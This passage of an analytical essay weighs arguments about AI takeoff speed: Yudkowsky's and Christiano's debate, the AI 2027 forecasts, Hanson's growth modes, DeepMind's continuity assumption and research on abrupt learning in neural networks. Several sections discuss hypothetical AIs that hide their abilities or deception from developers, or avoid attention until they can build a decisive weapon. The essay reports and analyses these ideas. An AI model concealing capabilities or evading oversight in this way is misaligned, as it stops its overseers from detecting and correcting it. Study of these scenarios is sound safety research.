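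A cycle is more regular, because the output of a process feeds back into the same process. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear chain reaction, which he and Soares used again in their book's supplement. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium that Fermi had calculated would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place, they withdrew a control rod a little at a time. At each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches and the radiation kept rising. The multiplication factor was only 1.0006, but the intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

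The comparison shows how a process can run away without any new mechanism, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AI might do so. One reader of the post objected that Fermi had a precise model that predicted the critical layer, while Yudkowsky was mostly warning that other people's models might miss something. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so software improvements won't multiply as regularly as neutrons.

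His third source of sudden change, insight, differs from the first two. Calculus made a huge range of problems easier to solve, but nobody could repeat Newton's discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful. A major insight into intelligence might therefore produce only one large step, unless it also made AIs better at finding insights.

In a follow-up post, *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky discusses Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse and hoped that computers would make people better at solving problems. Yudkowsky doubts that computer science would be very far behind without the mouse. He thinks the gains that count are the ones people can use to build better tools, which they then use to build still better ones. By this standard, an AI that is merely good at AI research might do much more to bring on the next step than one that is excellent at office work.

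### How the intervals could shrink

Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, but each advance is 1.4 times as hard as the last. Each generation then takes 1.4/2, or 0.7, times as long as its predecessor. If the first takes 6 months, the next three take 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months. However many generations follow, the whole series takes less than 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months. The first four take about 15 of those months, so all the later ones arrive within the remaining five.

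With slightly different numbers, the steps spread out instead. If each advance is 2.2 times as hard as the last, the intervals grow by 10% each time, from 6 months to 6.6 and then 7.3, even though the AIs still double the speed of research with every generation. Whether the steps get closer together depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson look at evidence on how much research effort has improved AI algorithms. They conclude that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns to research effort, even without more chips. They think there are possible ways around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train an AI from scratch and the large amount of computing power that good experiments often need.

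In the example, if every generation needs at least two months of training, the intervals stop shrinking at two months. Six generations then take about 19 months, and new ones keep arriving every two months after that. The steps are still close together, but training time would keep them distinct, since people would have at least two months with each generation before the next was ready. If developers avoided the delay by continually updating one model, they would speed up the loop and remove those gaps, so progress would be very steep but continuous.

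Slow experiments limit how fast research can go. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of researchers' time, AIs that did everything else instantly could make research at most five times as fast. Running more copies of an AI researcher wouldn't help much if they all had to share the same chips. Progress could also slow if a method runs out of easy gains.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in which AIs improve only software from one in which they also improve chip technology, and from a "full-stack" one in which they also help to build the chips. They argue that the hardware loops could still take off if the software loop never starts or soon levels off. This could produce several surges in a row, but not necessarily close together, because the authors expect the later loops to start more gradually, since factories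 take longer to build than programs.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history has an example of growth speeding up in steps. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models estimates of world output over the last two million years as a few periods of steady growth. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming and industry each made growth more than a hundred times faster than it had been in the previous period.

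One explanation he considers is that a new way of growing doesn't work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Thresholds like these would produce something like a series of steps.

Hunting and farming each lasted for roughly eight or nine doublings of output. Output grew much faster under farming, so that era took about 7,000 years, compared with about two million for hunting. Hanson calculates that if another transition resembled the earlier ones, output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He doesn't extend the pattern further, and says it seems unreasonable to expect an endless series of faster modes. But if the next mode also lasted for eight doublings, it would end in 10 to 18 weeks, and another could begin. On this reading, the steps come close together because each takes a similar amount of growth to reach and growth keeps getting faster.

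Two transitions and very rough estimates of prehistoric populations are weak evidence for this. The transitions also differed from each other. Hanson's formula has a parameter for how abruptly one mode gives way to the next, which is high for farming and low for industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting quite sharply because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other, so the changeover was slower. An AI economy that still depended on existing power stations and chip factories might follow the slower pattern.

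"Sudden" is also relative to how fast the old economy grew. Hanson explains in *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One* (Fox Business, 2016) that each transition happened within one doubling time of the old economy. By that measure, the shift from farming to industry could have taken up to about 900 years and still counted as sudden.

Other writers see one long acceleration in the same history. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and finally 15, ending in 1975. On average, each doubling took about 55% as long as the one before. Anyone extending that series in 1975 would have expected infinitely many more doublings by about 1993.

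Instead the next one took 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. A likely reason is that the feedback loop lost a link. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, but Hanson notes that in the last century wealth has grown faster than population. AI could restore the link if extra output bought more AI researchers. Still, the slowdown is a good reason not to assume that a series of shrinking intervals will continue just because it has held so far.

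### The *AI 2027* milestones

The best-known forecast of AI advancing in several steps close together comes from the scenario *AI 2027*. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), names four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding work of the best human engineers, but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any human. An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

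| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
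| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

Human researchers would need more than a century to cover this distance, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AIs to cover it in about a year without more training compute. They assume that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole becomes only five times faster, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

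The intervals in the scenario shrink from five months to three and then one, but the median forecasts are four, four and five months apart. The AIs get much faster at research, but the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate. The milestones still come close together, but they don't speed up as they do in the 20-month example. The forecasts are also very uncertain, with an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

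Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first two milestones coincide, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and an AI trained to code superbly might turn out to be just as good at research. They give a 55% chance that it would lack some research skills because its training never taught them, and a 30% chance that the gap would be a real scientific problem, such as how to learn from much less data. The two steps could therefore merge into one or have a long pause between them.

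The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

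By August, the forecasters had added the time it takes to train new AI systems to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Halstead suspected that the model still missed other delays of this kind. To allow for them, he gave a 25% chance that going from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take at least six months, however fast the model predicted it would be.

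In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in November, mostly because of new measurements of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If both happened in 2027, the two steps would be less than a year apart. But less than three months earlier, under even the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance. Their forecasts are useful for judging the general shape of a takeoff, but much less useful for judging whether the steps would be three months apart or nine.

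The milestones in *AI 2027* also suggest more distinct steps than the forecast assumes. In the original simulation, the speed of research rises quickly but smoothly, from 5 times the human rate to 25 and beyond, and the milestones only mark points along the way. Distinct steps would need another cause, such as separate training runs or a skill that emerges all at once.

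## The case for fast progress without jumps

AI could progress as fast as it does in *AI 2027* without any distinct steps. The best-known argument for this is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. So before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a very powerful one that is already transforming the world.

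### Why competition would smooth progress

Christiano accepts that a well-funded newcomer can leap ahead in a neglected field. In a 2021 online chat debate with Yudkowsky, he said this had happened in Go, where individual programmers had set the standard until a large laboratory started working on it. He thought even that leap equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He estimated that spending on AI research was then about $10 billion a year and guessed that it would reach trillions before a takeoff. With that much money at stake, developers would already have found the easy gains.

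Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales could go from almost nothing to millions overnight once somebody noticed, but only a chief executive strangely indifferent to profit would have let the company go years without one.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to the research feedback loop. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the debate, he said AI should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, and asked why that would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much to research as people do, and its contribution doubles every year. It will match people's contribution after nearly seven years, and total research effort will rise by only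 a third in the last year. Christiano expected AI's impact to take about a year to double when it overtakes people, rather than weeks, and later doublings to be faster.

He made one exception: he thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day started. By the same logic, a ban on using AI this way could cause a jump when it lapsed that wouldn't have happened without the ban.

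Yudkowsky objected that having most of a technology doesn't give people most of its effects. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't just aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

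These examples show that an almost complete technology can be nearly worthless. But few people were working on powered flight or digital money at the time, and Christiano expects leaps in fields that get so little effort. Nuclear weapons are a better example for Yudkowsky, because the United States put an enormous effort into them and the first one used in war still destroyed a city. Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of DeepMind's safety plan, replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested a bomb, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI.

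### The economic test

Christiano expressed his view as a forecast that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although growth would be faster than at any time in modern economic history.

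He set the threshold so that failing the test would break with almost all historical precedent. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for exceptions, cases where output doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. One case that nearly qualified came after output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth that followed may have been recovery.

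The test is a better measure of speed than of jumps. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked through a case in which AIs are perfect substitutes for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total almost doubled. Slight growth in human output would have completed the doubling. The same calculation gives different results for other growth rates.

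| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 0.33 | 1.3 times |

AI output grows along a smooth exponential curve in every row, yet the bottom two rows count as fast takeoffs. It would therefore be poor evidence of a jump if the world economy failed Christiano's test, but passing would be good evidence against a single jump by AI that had previously had little economic effect, because AI would have been doing a large share of the world's work for some time.

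Christiano himself had become less confident that takeoff would be slow but more confident that it would be smooth. In the same comment, he raised his estimate of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary. He put the chance of the kind of sudden leap Bensinger had described below 10%, and said his estimate had kept falling.

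Yudkowsky rejected the economic test for another reason. He expected economic growth to stay ordinary until an AI killed everyone, because regulators and bureaucracies hold back most useful technology. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, for example, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence doubles every six months and must quadruple before it can build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to avoid attention for a year, and economic growth would look ordinary during that time.

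Both objections are good reasons not to wait for a warning from economic statistics, but they don't show that the weaker systems wouldn't exist. A laboratory could have an AI that designs excellent vaccines, and study it closely, years before regulators approved any of them.

Tom Davidson's forecast of takeoff speeds avoids some of these problems because it is about what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimated the time from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% less than a year and 50% less than three years. Growth is smooth in the model behind these odds, so even the shortest of these takeoffs doesn't require a jump.

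### Systems in between

Kulveit thinks intermediate systems would give people extra attempts at alignment. People could also try to align an AI about as capable as themselves and use it to help align the next one.

His example is a company that trains a large model and keeps testing how well it can deceive people. If progress is continuous, the company will at some point have a model with some tendency to deceive but little skill at it, because the model won't go from hopeless at deception to unstoppable in one training step. Researchers could try out their alignment methods on that model, and its clumsy attempts might convince people who had dismissed the danger. The company could also track the test scores and slow down or stop training if they started rising faster.

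Yudkowsky had already raised a difficulty with this in the 2021 debate. He argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a strong reason to wait until it can hide everything, because its developers would otherwise catch it. A small gain in ability could therefore completely change its behaviour. He also expected developers to misread the early signs. When a weaker AI learned to avoid actions that its operators disliked, they would probably praise it for being good.

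The curve might flatten just as the model learned to hide its abilities, which is a serious problem for the plan to stop when the curve gets steep. Kulveit's argument is strongest for models too weak to realise they should hide, so companies would have to start testing early and keep the results. He doesn't claim that continuity is enough by itself. He can imagine people aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

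### From preschooler to superintelligence in a day

Byrnes asked Kulveit about an AI that climbs from preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. He argued that this case would count as continuous by Kulveit's definition but seemed to provide none of the benefits Kulveit had listed. He didn't claim that it was realistic.

Kulveit replied that the developer could stop the run, and that a system that learned so quickly would probably have had predecessors that also learned fast and generalised well, so the world would already look very different. Byrnes then supposed that the algorithm was radically new, which ruled out such predecessors. Kulveit still expected a sensible developer to stop in time, perhaps because people had already learned to be careful from a smaller AI disaster.

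They also disagreed about a version that takes two years. Byrnes expected the safety problems to have no easy solutions, and competition to rule out a pause. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping in time, because AIs might become good at manipulating people before reaching human level in general, which could alarm the public. Companies might also feel less pressure to race if narrower AI services were already making plenty of money.

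Whether the 24-hour curve is continuous in any useful sense depends on what the developer does during the run. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every hour. By the end of the second day, it has two dozen systems with abilities between a preschooler's and a superintelligence's, and researchers could spend months on any one of them. But if each checkpoint takes a week to test, training will finish long before the first results arrive. The company would have to pause to test each checkpoint, which would turn one day of training into nearly six months. Kulveit's answer therefore works only for a company willing to wait that long.

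### DeepMind's evidence

Google DeepMind has based much of its safety planning on the assumption that general capabilities won't jump relative to computing power, data and research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this assumption "approximate continuity" and supports it with arguments about research in general and evidence from language models.

The general argument is that a heavily funded field splits into many smaller problems. If solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and a surprise in one makes little difference. For example, if 100 lines of work contribute equally, a breakthrough that triples the output of one raises the total by 2%. If progress instead requires solving all the problems, the unsolved ones limit what the solved ones can contribute.

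This explains well why progress in a large field usually looks smooth, but it doesn't cover every case. When several problems are complementary, solving the last one can bring all the gains that solving the others had made possible. A new method of learning like the one Byrnes expects would also improve many lines of work at once. The DeepMind team accepts part of this and says that a large enough paradigm shift would force it to rethink its approach.

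The evidence from language models is mostly about averages over many tasks. The team cites Owen, who found that researchers could predict scores on two broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times as much training compute. Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point with a twentieth of the compute used to train the target model. Ruan and colleagues found that something like general competence rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

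An error of 20 points is large if a model becomes dangerous at a particular score. A forecast of 50% would be compatible with any score from 30% to 70%. So these results are stronger evidence against a leap from useless to superhuman than against a smaller surprise that still matters.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. The team looked for cases in which a larger model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and found only a few. In one, GPT-3 learned to solve a set of mathematical word problems. In another, GPT-4 succeeded on a task that researchers had chosen because larger models tend to get it wrong. In both cases, compute increased by a factor of about ten or more, so smaller increases might have revealed models with intermediate scores.

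In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Albanie, who worked on these assumptions for the paper, to suppose that the company needed new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AIs would have to do much of the safety work at that speed. If the company couldn't be confident enough in the measures for the next period, it would have to stop.

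### Breaks in the history of technology

The DeepMind team also relies on AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, which examined 38 trends and found ten breaks, each equal to more than a century of progress. The researchers looked for trends that might contain breaks, so ten in 38 isn't an estimate of how often technologies jump.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, separately made such an estimate and got 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Besides citing the lack of new physics, he argued that the field was already 60 years old and that researchers might have found most of the easy improvements. He also noted that a break close to human-level AI is a more specific prediction than a break somewhere along the way.

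Several of the ten breaks were on measures of little practical importance. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells to about six times the previous record height but achieved little militarily. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic was more useful, and it is an example of a threshold effect. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships by the time one had the range to cross, so the flight broke the record for the fastest crossing by a wide margin.

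AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare on measures people care about, and that no argument so far gives a convincing reason to think they are more likely in AI. The group still considers the question open. It treats measures that start from zero separately, because its method would count the first unit of anything as infinitely many years of progress. That leaves out the Wright brothers' first flight, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples.

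AI Impacts has a reasonable answer to this. The first aeroplane "started high" on some measures, since nobody had to build tiny ones before one with a 40-foot wingspan. But if a new invention is important from the start, it should also cause a break on some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, and the survey would count that. This answer works well for inventions that people sell or use, but less well for an AI that stays inside a laboratory until it is dangerous, because the broader measures would change too late to be useful.

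### Curves drawn afterwards

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that any smooth curve people draw after general AI arrives probably won't measure what matters most in practice, and that nobody could have identified that curve beforehand. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective intelligence triples every year from a very low start. It is the subject of a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 points to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but people discover the right scale only later.

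Some smooth curve will pass through any finite set of points, so fitting one after an event doesn't prove that the event was predictable. DeepMind's researchers admit to a similar problem with benchmarks. When a model suddenly improves on a measure that people care about, researchers can often find another measure on which it had been improving steadily, but they may not have known to look at it beforehand.

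The reply has much less force against forecasts made in advance, as Christiano's were in his economic test. He complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprising developments without having predicted them. When they tried to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap within two, so neither outcome could be much evidence for his view. Choosing a measure afterwards can also make progress look jumpier than it was. Kulveit expects some curves to show sudden jumps too, mostly on measures that nobody cares about.

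The reply also doesn't show that usable intermediate systems would be missing. In Alexander's example, developers who tested the AI every month would never see its intelligence rise by more than about 10% between tests, even in the year when it transformed society. They could experiment on a system at 100 points and another at 110 even if they didn't know those scores existed, but they would have no reliable idea of how many months they had left.

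## What sudden learning inside neural networks shows

The case for each pattern has so far rested mostly on history, economics and analogy. Neural networks also provide direct evidence, because researchers can train a small one hundreds of times and save checkpoints to see how each ability develops. Many abilities appear abruptly. How much this matters for a sharp left turn depends on how many of them appear together.

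### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models isn't enough to predict such an ability. Some of the best examples came from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, where performance on seven tasks rose sharply at a certain model size.

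Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score often creates the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that non-linear or discontinuous scores make abilities seem emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable improvement.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model passes only if it gets all ten right, and its errors are independent.

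| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit rises steadily, while the pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The multiplication is the same as in the earlier example of ten abilities, but here the model uses one ability ten times.

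The climb is still gradual, though. For the pass rate to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate on each step has to fall roughly 20-fold, from about 21% to 1%. If each tenfold increase in training compute cut the error rate to a quarter of its previous level, that would take slightly more than two such increases. A developer who trained each new model with ten times the compute of the last would see at least two models with pass rates between 10% and 90%, so in practice this would not be a jump.

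*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one. For a sharp left turn, both scores are useful. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them goes wrong, so the pass-or-fail score is a better measure of the danger, but a score that gives partial credit provides an earlier warning.

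Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested Schaeffer's explanation on model checkpoints, using two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three measures improved markedly once the model's loss, the prediction error that training reduces, fell below a certain level. But loss usually falls slowly as compute grows, so an improvement that looks sharp when plotted against loss can take a long stretch of training.

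### Whether smooth scores make jumps predictable

On the seven BIG-bench tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answers rose smoothly even though accuracy jumped. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez argued that developers might therefore be able to predict sharp left turns. If models were becoming steadily more likely to deceive people or seek power, developers could track the trend and test remedies before any model behaved that way.

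The pseudonymous writer Gwern asked which point on each smooth curve was supposed to predict the jump. Gwern also objected that Perez had shown the smooth curves only for tasks with jumps. If the curves looked much the same for tasks on which models made no visible progress, they would not help tell the two kinds of task apart.

Perez then narrowed his claim, saying that the direction of the trend could help show whether a behaviour would eventually appear, but not exactly when.

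Even this is uncertain, because larger models write more coherently about everything, so the likelihood of coherent deception may rise just because the likelihood of all coherent text does. One commenter pointed to a graph by Wei and colleagues in which the log-likelihoods of right and wrong answers rose together until training compute passed about 10²² operations, then separated. Before that point, tracking only the right answers would have shown a rise that had little to do with their being right.

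Christiano still thought the smooth curves were good evidence of gradual change within the models. If the tendency towards the right answer grows slightly with each larger model, accuracy will rise sharply once that tendency is large compared with the random variation in the models' outputs. He expected researchers could work out roughly where this would happen, and suggested testing that expectation by asking people to predict large models' scores from smaller models' results.

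Gwern replied that a smooth curve isn't necessarily a better guide than a jagged one to what is happening inside the network, because an abrupt internal change might have little effect on the smooth measure. Gwern's example was the formation of induction heads, a real internal transition that is nearly invisible in the overall loss.

Christiano agreed that an average over all text can hide a new skill, and expected many such cases in larger models. But he doubted that this explained the BIG-bench results, because the smooth log-likelihoods and the jumps in accuracy came from the same questions. He seems right about those tasks. Gwern is still right more broadly that a smooth overall loss is weak evidence that nothing abrupt is happening inside a model.

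### Induction heads

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a story, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

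*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training to find out when they became good at in-context learning. In-context learning means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

The difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same period, 1% or 2% of the way through training for the large models.

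The overall loss showed only a small bump. Even that is unusual, because most new abilities, including arithmetic, have far too little effect to show up in an average over all text.

Further experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form these heads, and they never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

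Of the changes that researchers have studied this closely, this one is perhaps the most like a jump across many domains, since it helps with almost any kind of text. But Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it happened in two stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and tracked a measure of its complexity, which is lower when there are more ways to alter the parameters without affecting the loss. They treated plateaus in this measure as boundaries between stages.

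| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or more tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that mark each token with the previous one |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and with them in-context learning |

The heads that would later work together began to connect before step 6,500, when the model's outputs had not yet measurably changed. Other training runs had similar stages, though the researchers don't claim that every transformer develops this way.

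Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, then examined individual heads in the same kind of model. They found that in-context learning developed at different times in the model's two induction heads, so the number of steps researchers count depends partly on how closely they look.

Whether separate stages give any warning depends on whether anyone could make use of the model between them. Around step 8,500, this model had half of the machinery for in-context learning, but its loss had barely changed since step 6,500. A researcher who knew what to look for could have learned from the model at that point, but a user would have noticed almost nothing and would have seen the two changes that the researchers found as one.

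### One transition that makes another possible

*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), describes two transitions within one steep fall in the loss. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and its loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in every run. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model suddenly got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both transitions still appeared when the researchers used continuous measures.

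To test whether the grammar skills depended on the specialised heads, the researchers penalised attention between grammatically related words. When they did this throughout training, the heads did not specialise and the more complex grammar skills never developed.

This is a small example of what Yudkowsky calls a cascade. It supports the idea that steps can come close together because each depends on the last, even if AI isn't speeding up its own development. The researchers compare it to a BIG-bench task in which models must find a checkmate in one move. Only large models could do this, but smaller ones had been improving steadily at suggesting legal moves.

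The order of events was not completely fixed either. Under the penalty, the model learned a different strategy earlier than usual. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage faded with longer training. So developers may sometimes be able to change the order in which a model learns things, if they understand it well enough.

### Progress beneath a flat curve

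A model can also make progress while its loss hardly moves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network of connected points. They did 18,544 training runs, with compute budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ operations for most tasks, and selected the best model at each budget. On six tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as compute increased, then dropped rapidly. Similar drops occurred within single runs.

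The researchers then looked for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need, such as whether to carry a 1 to the next column. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen and tested it on another 1,000. As a baseline, they did the same with networks whose parameters were still random.

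The probes could detect some of these quantities, which the researchers call quiet features, well before the loss fell. To test whether the models needed these features, the researchers altered the internal activity just enough that a probe could no longer detect a feature, then compared the damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra change in accuracy (percentage points) |
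|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Digit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Digit of the first number | −0.05 |
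| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | −43.6 |
| Largest run of numbers, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

Most of the features clearly matter. But removing the digit of the first number made no real difference in 16-bit addition or multiplication, so a probe can find a feature that a model doesn't rely on.

The researchers suspect that the loss stays flat because partial progress on these tasks brings little benefit until all the parts are in place. A few correct carries, for example, don't prevent mistakes in the answer. This is good evidence that a steady build-up can produce a sudden result, and it suggests that the build-up can be visible inside the network. But the researchers knew which features to look for because they already knew the algorithm, and nobody has a comparable list of features for deception or for skill at biology.

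### Smooth curves made of small jumps

The overall loss of a language model falls smoothly even though individual skills arrive abruptly. In 2023, Eric Michaud and three colleagues proposed that this happens because networks learn separate skills, which they called quanta, in a fixed order, and how often each skill is useful follows a power law.

Suppose that the kth skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/n, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the error to about a tenth. The total error follows a smooth, predictable curve even though the model learns each skill in a sudden jump. Learning the hundredth skill, for example, lowers the remaining error by only about 1%, which is too little to notice in the total.

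*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides some direct evidence for jumps of this kind. The researchers trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time. The groups matched the positions of the digits. Splitting the loss on each example according to the direction in which the parameters were moving also revealed when the model learned to carry. The ordinary loss curves had hidden this because one example can depend on several skills.

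The theory gives some support to the view that progress will be fast but without jumps. A model with thousands of skills gains relatively little from each new one, so its general ability should rise smoothly. But the loss weights skills by how often they come up in text, not by how much they matter, so a rare skill could make a model far more dangerous without visibly changing its loss.

### Differences between training runs

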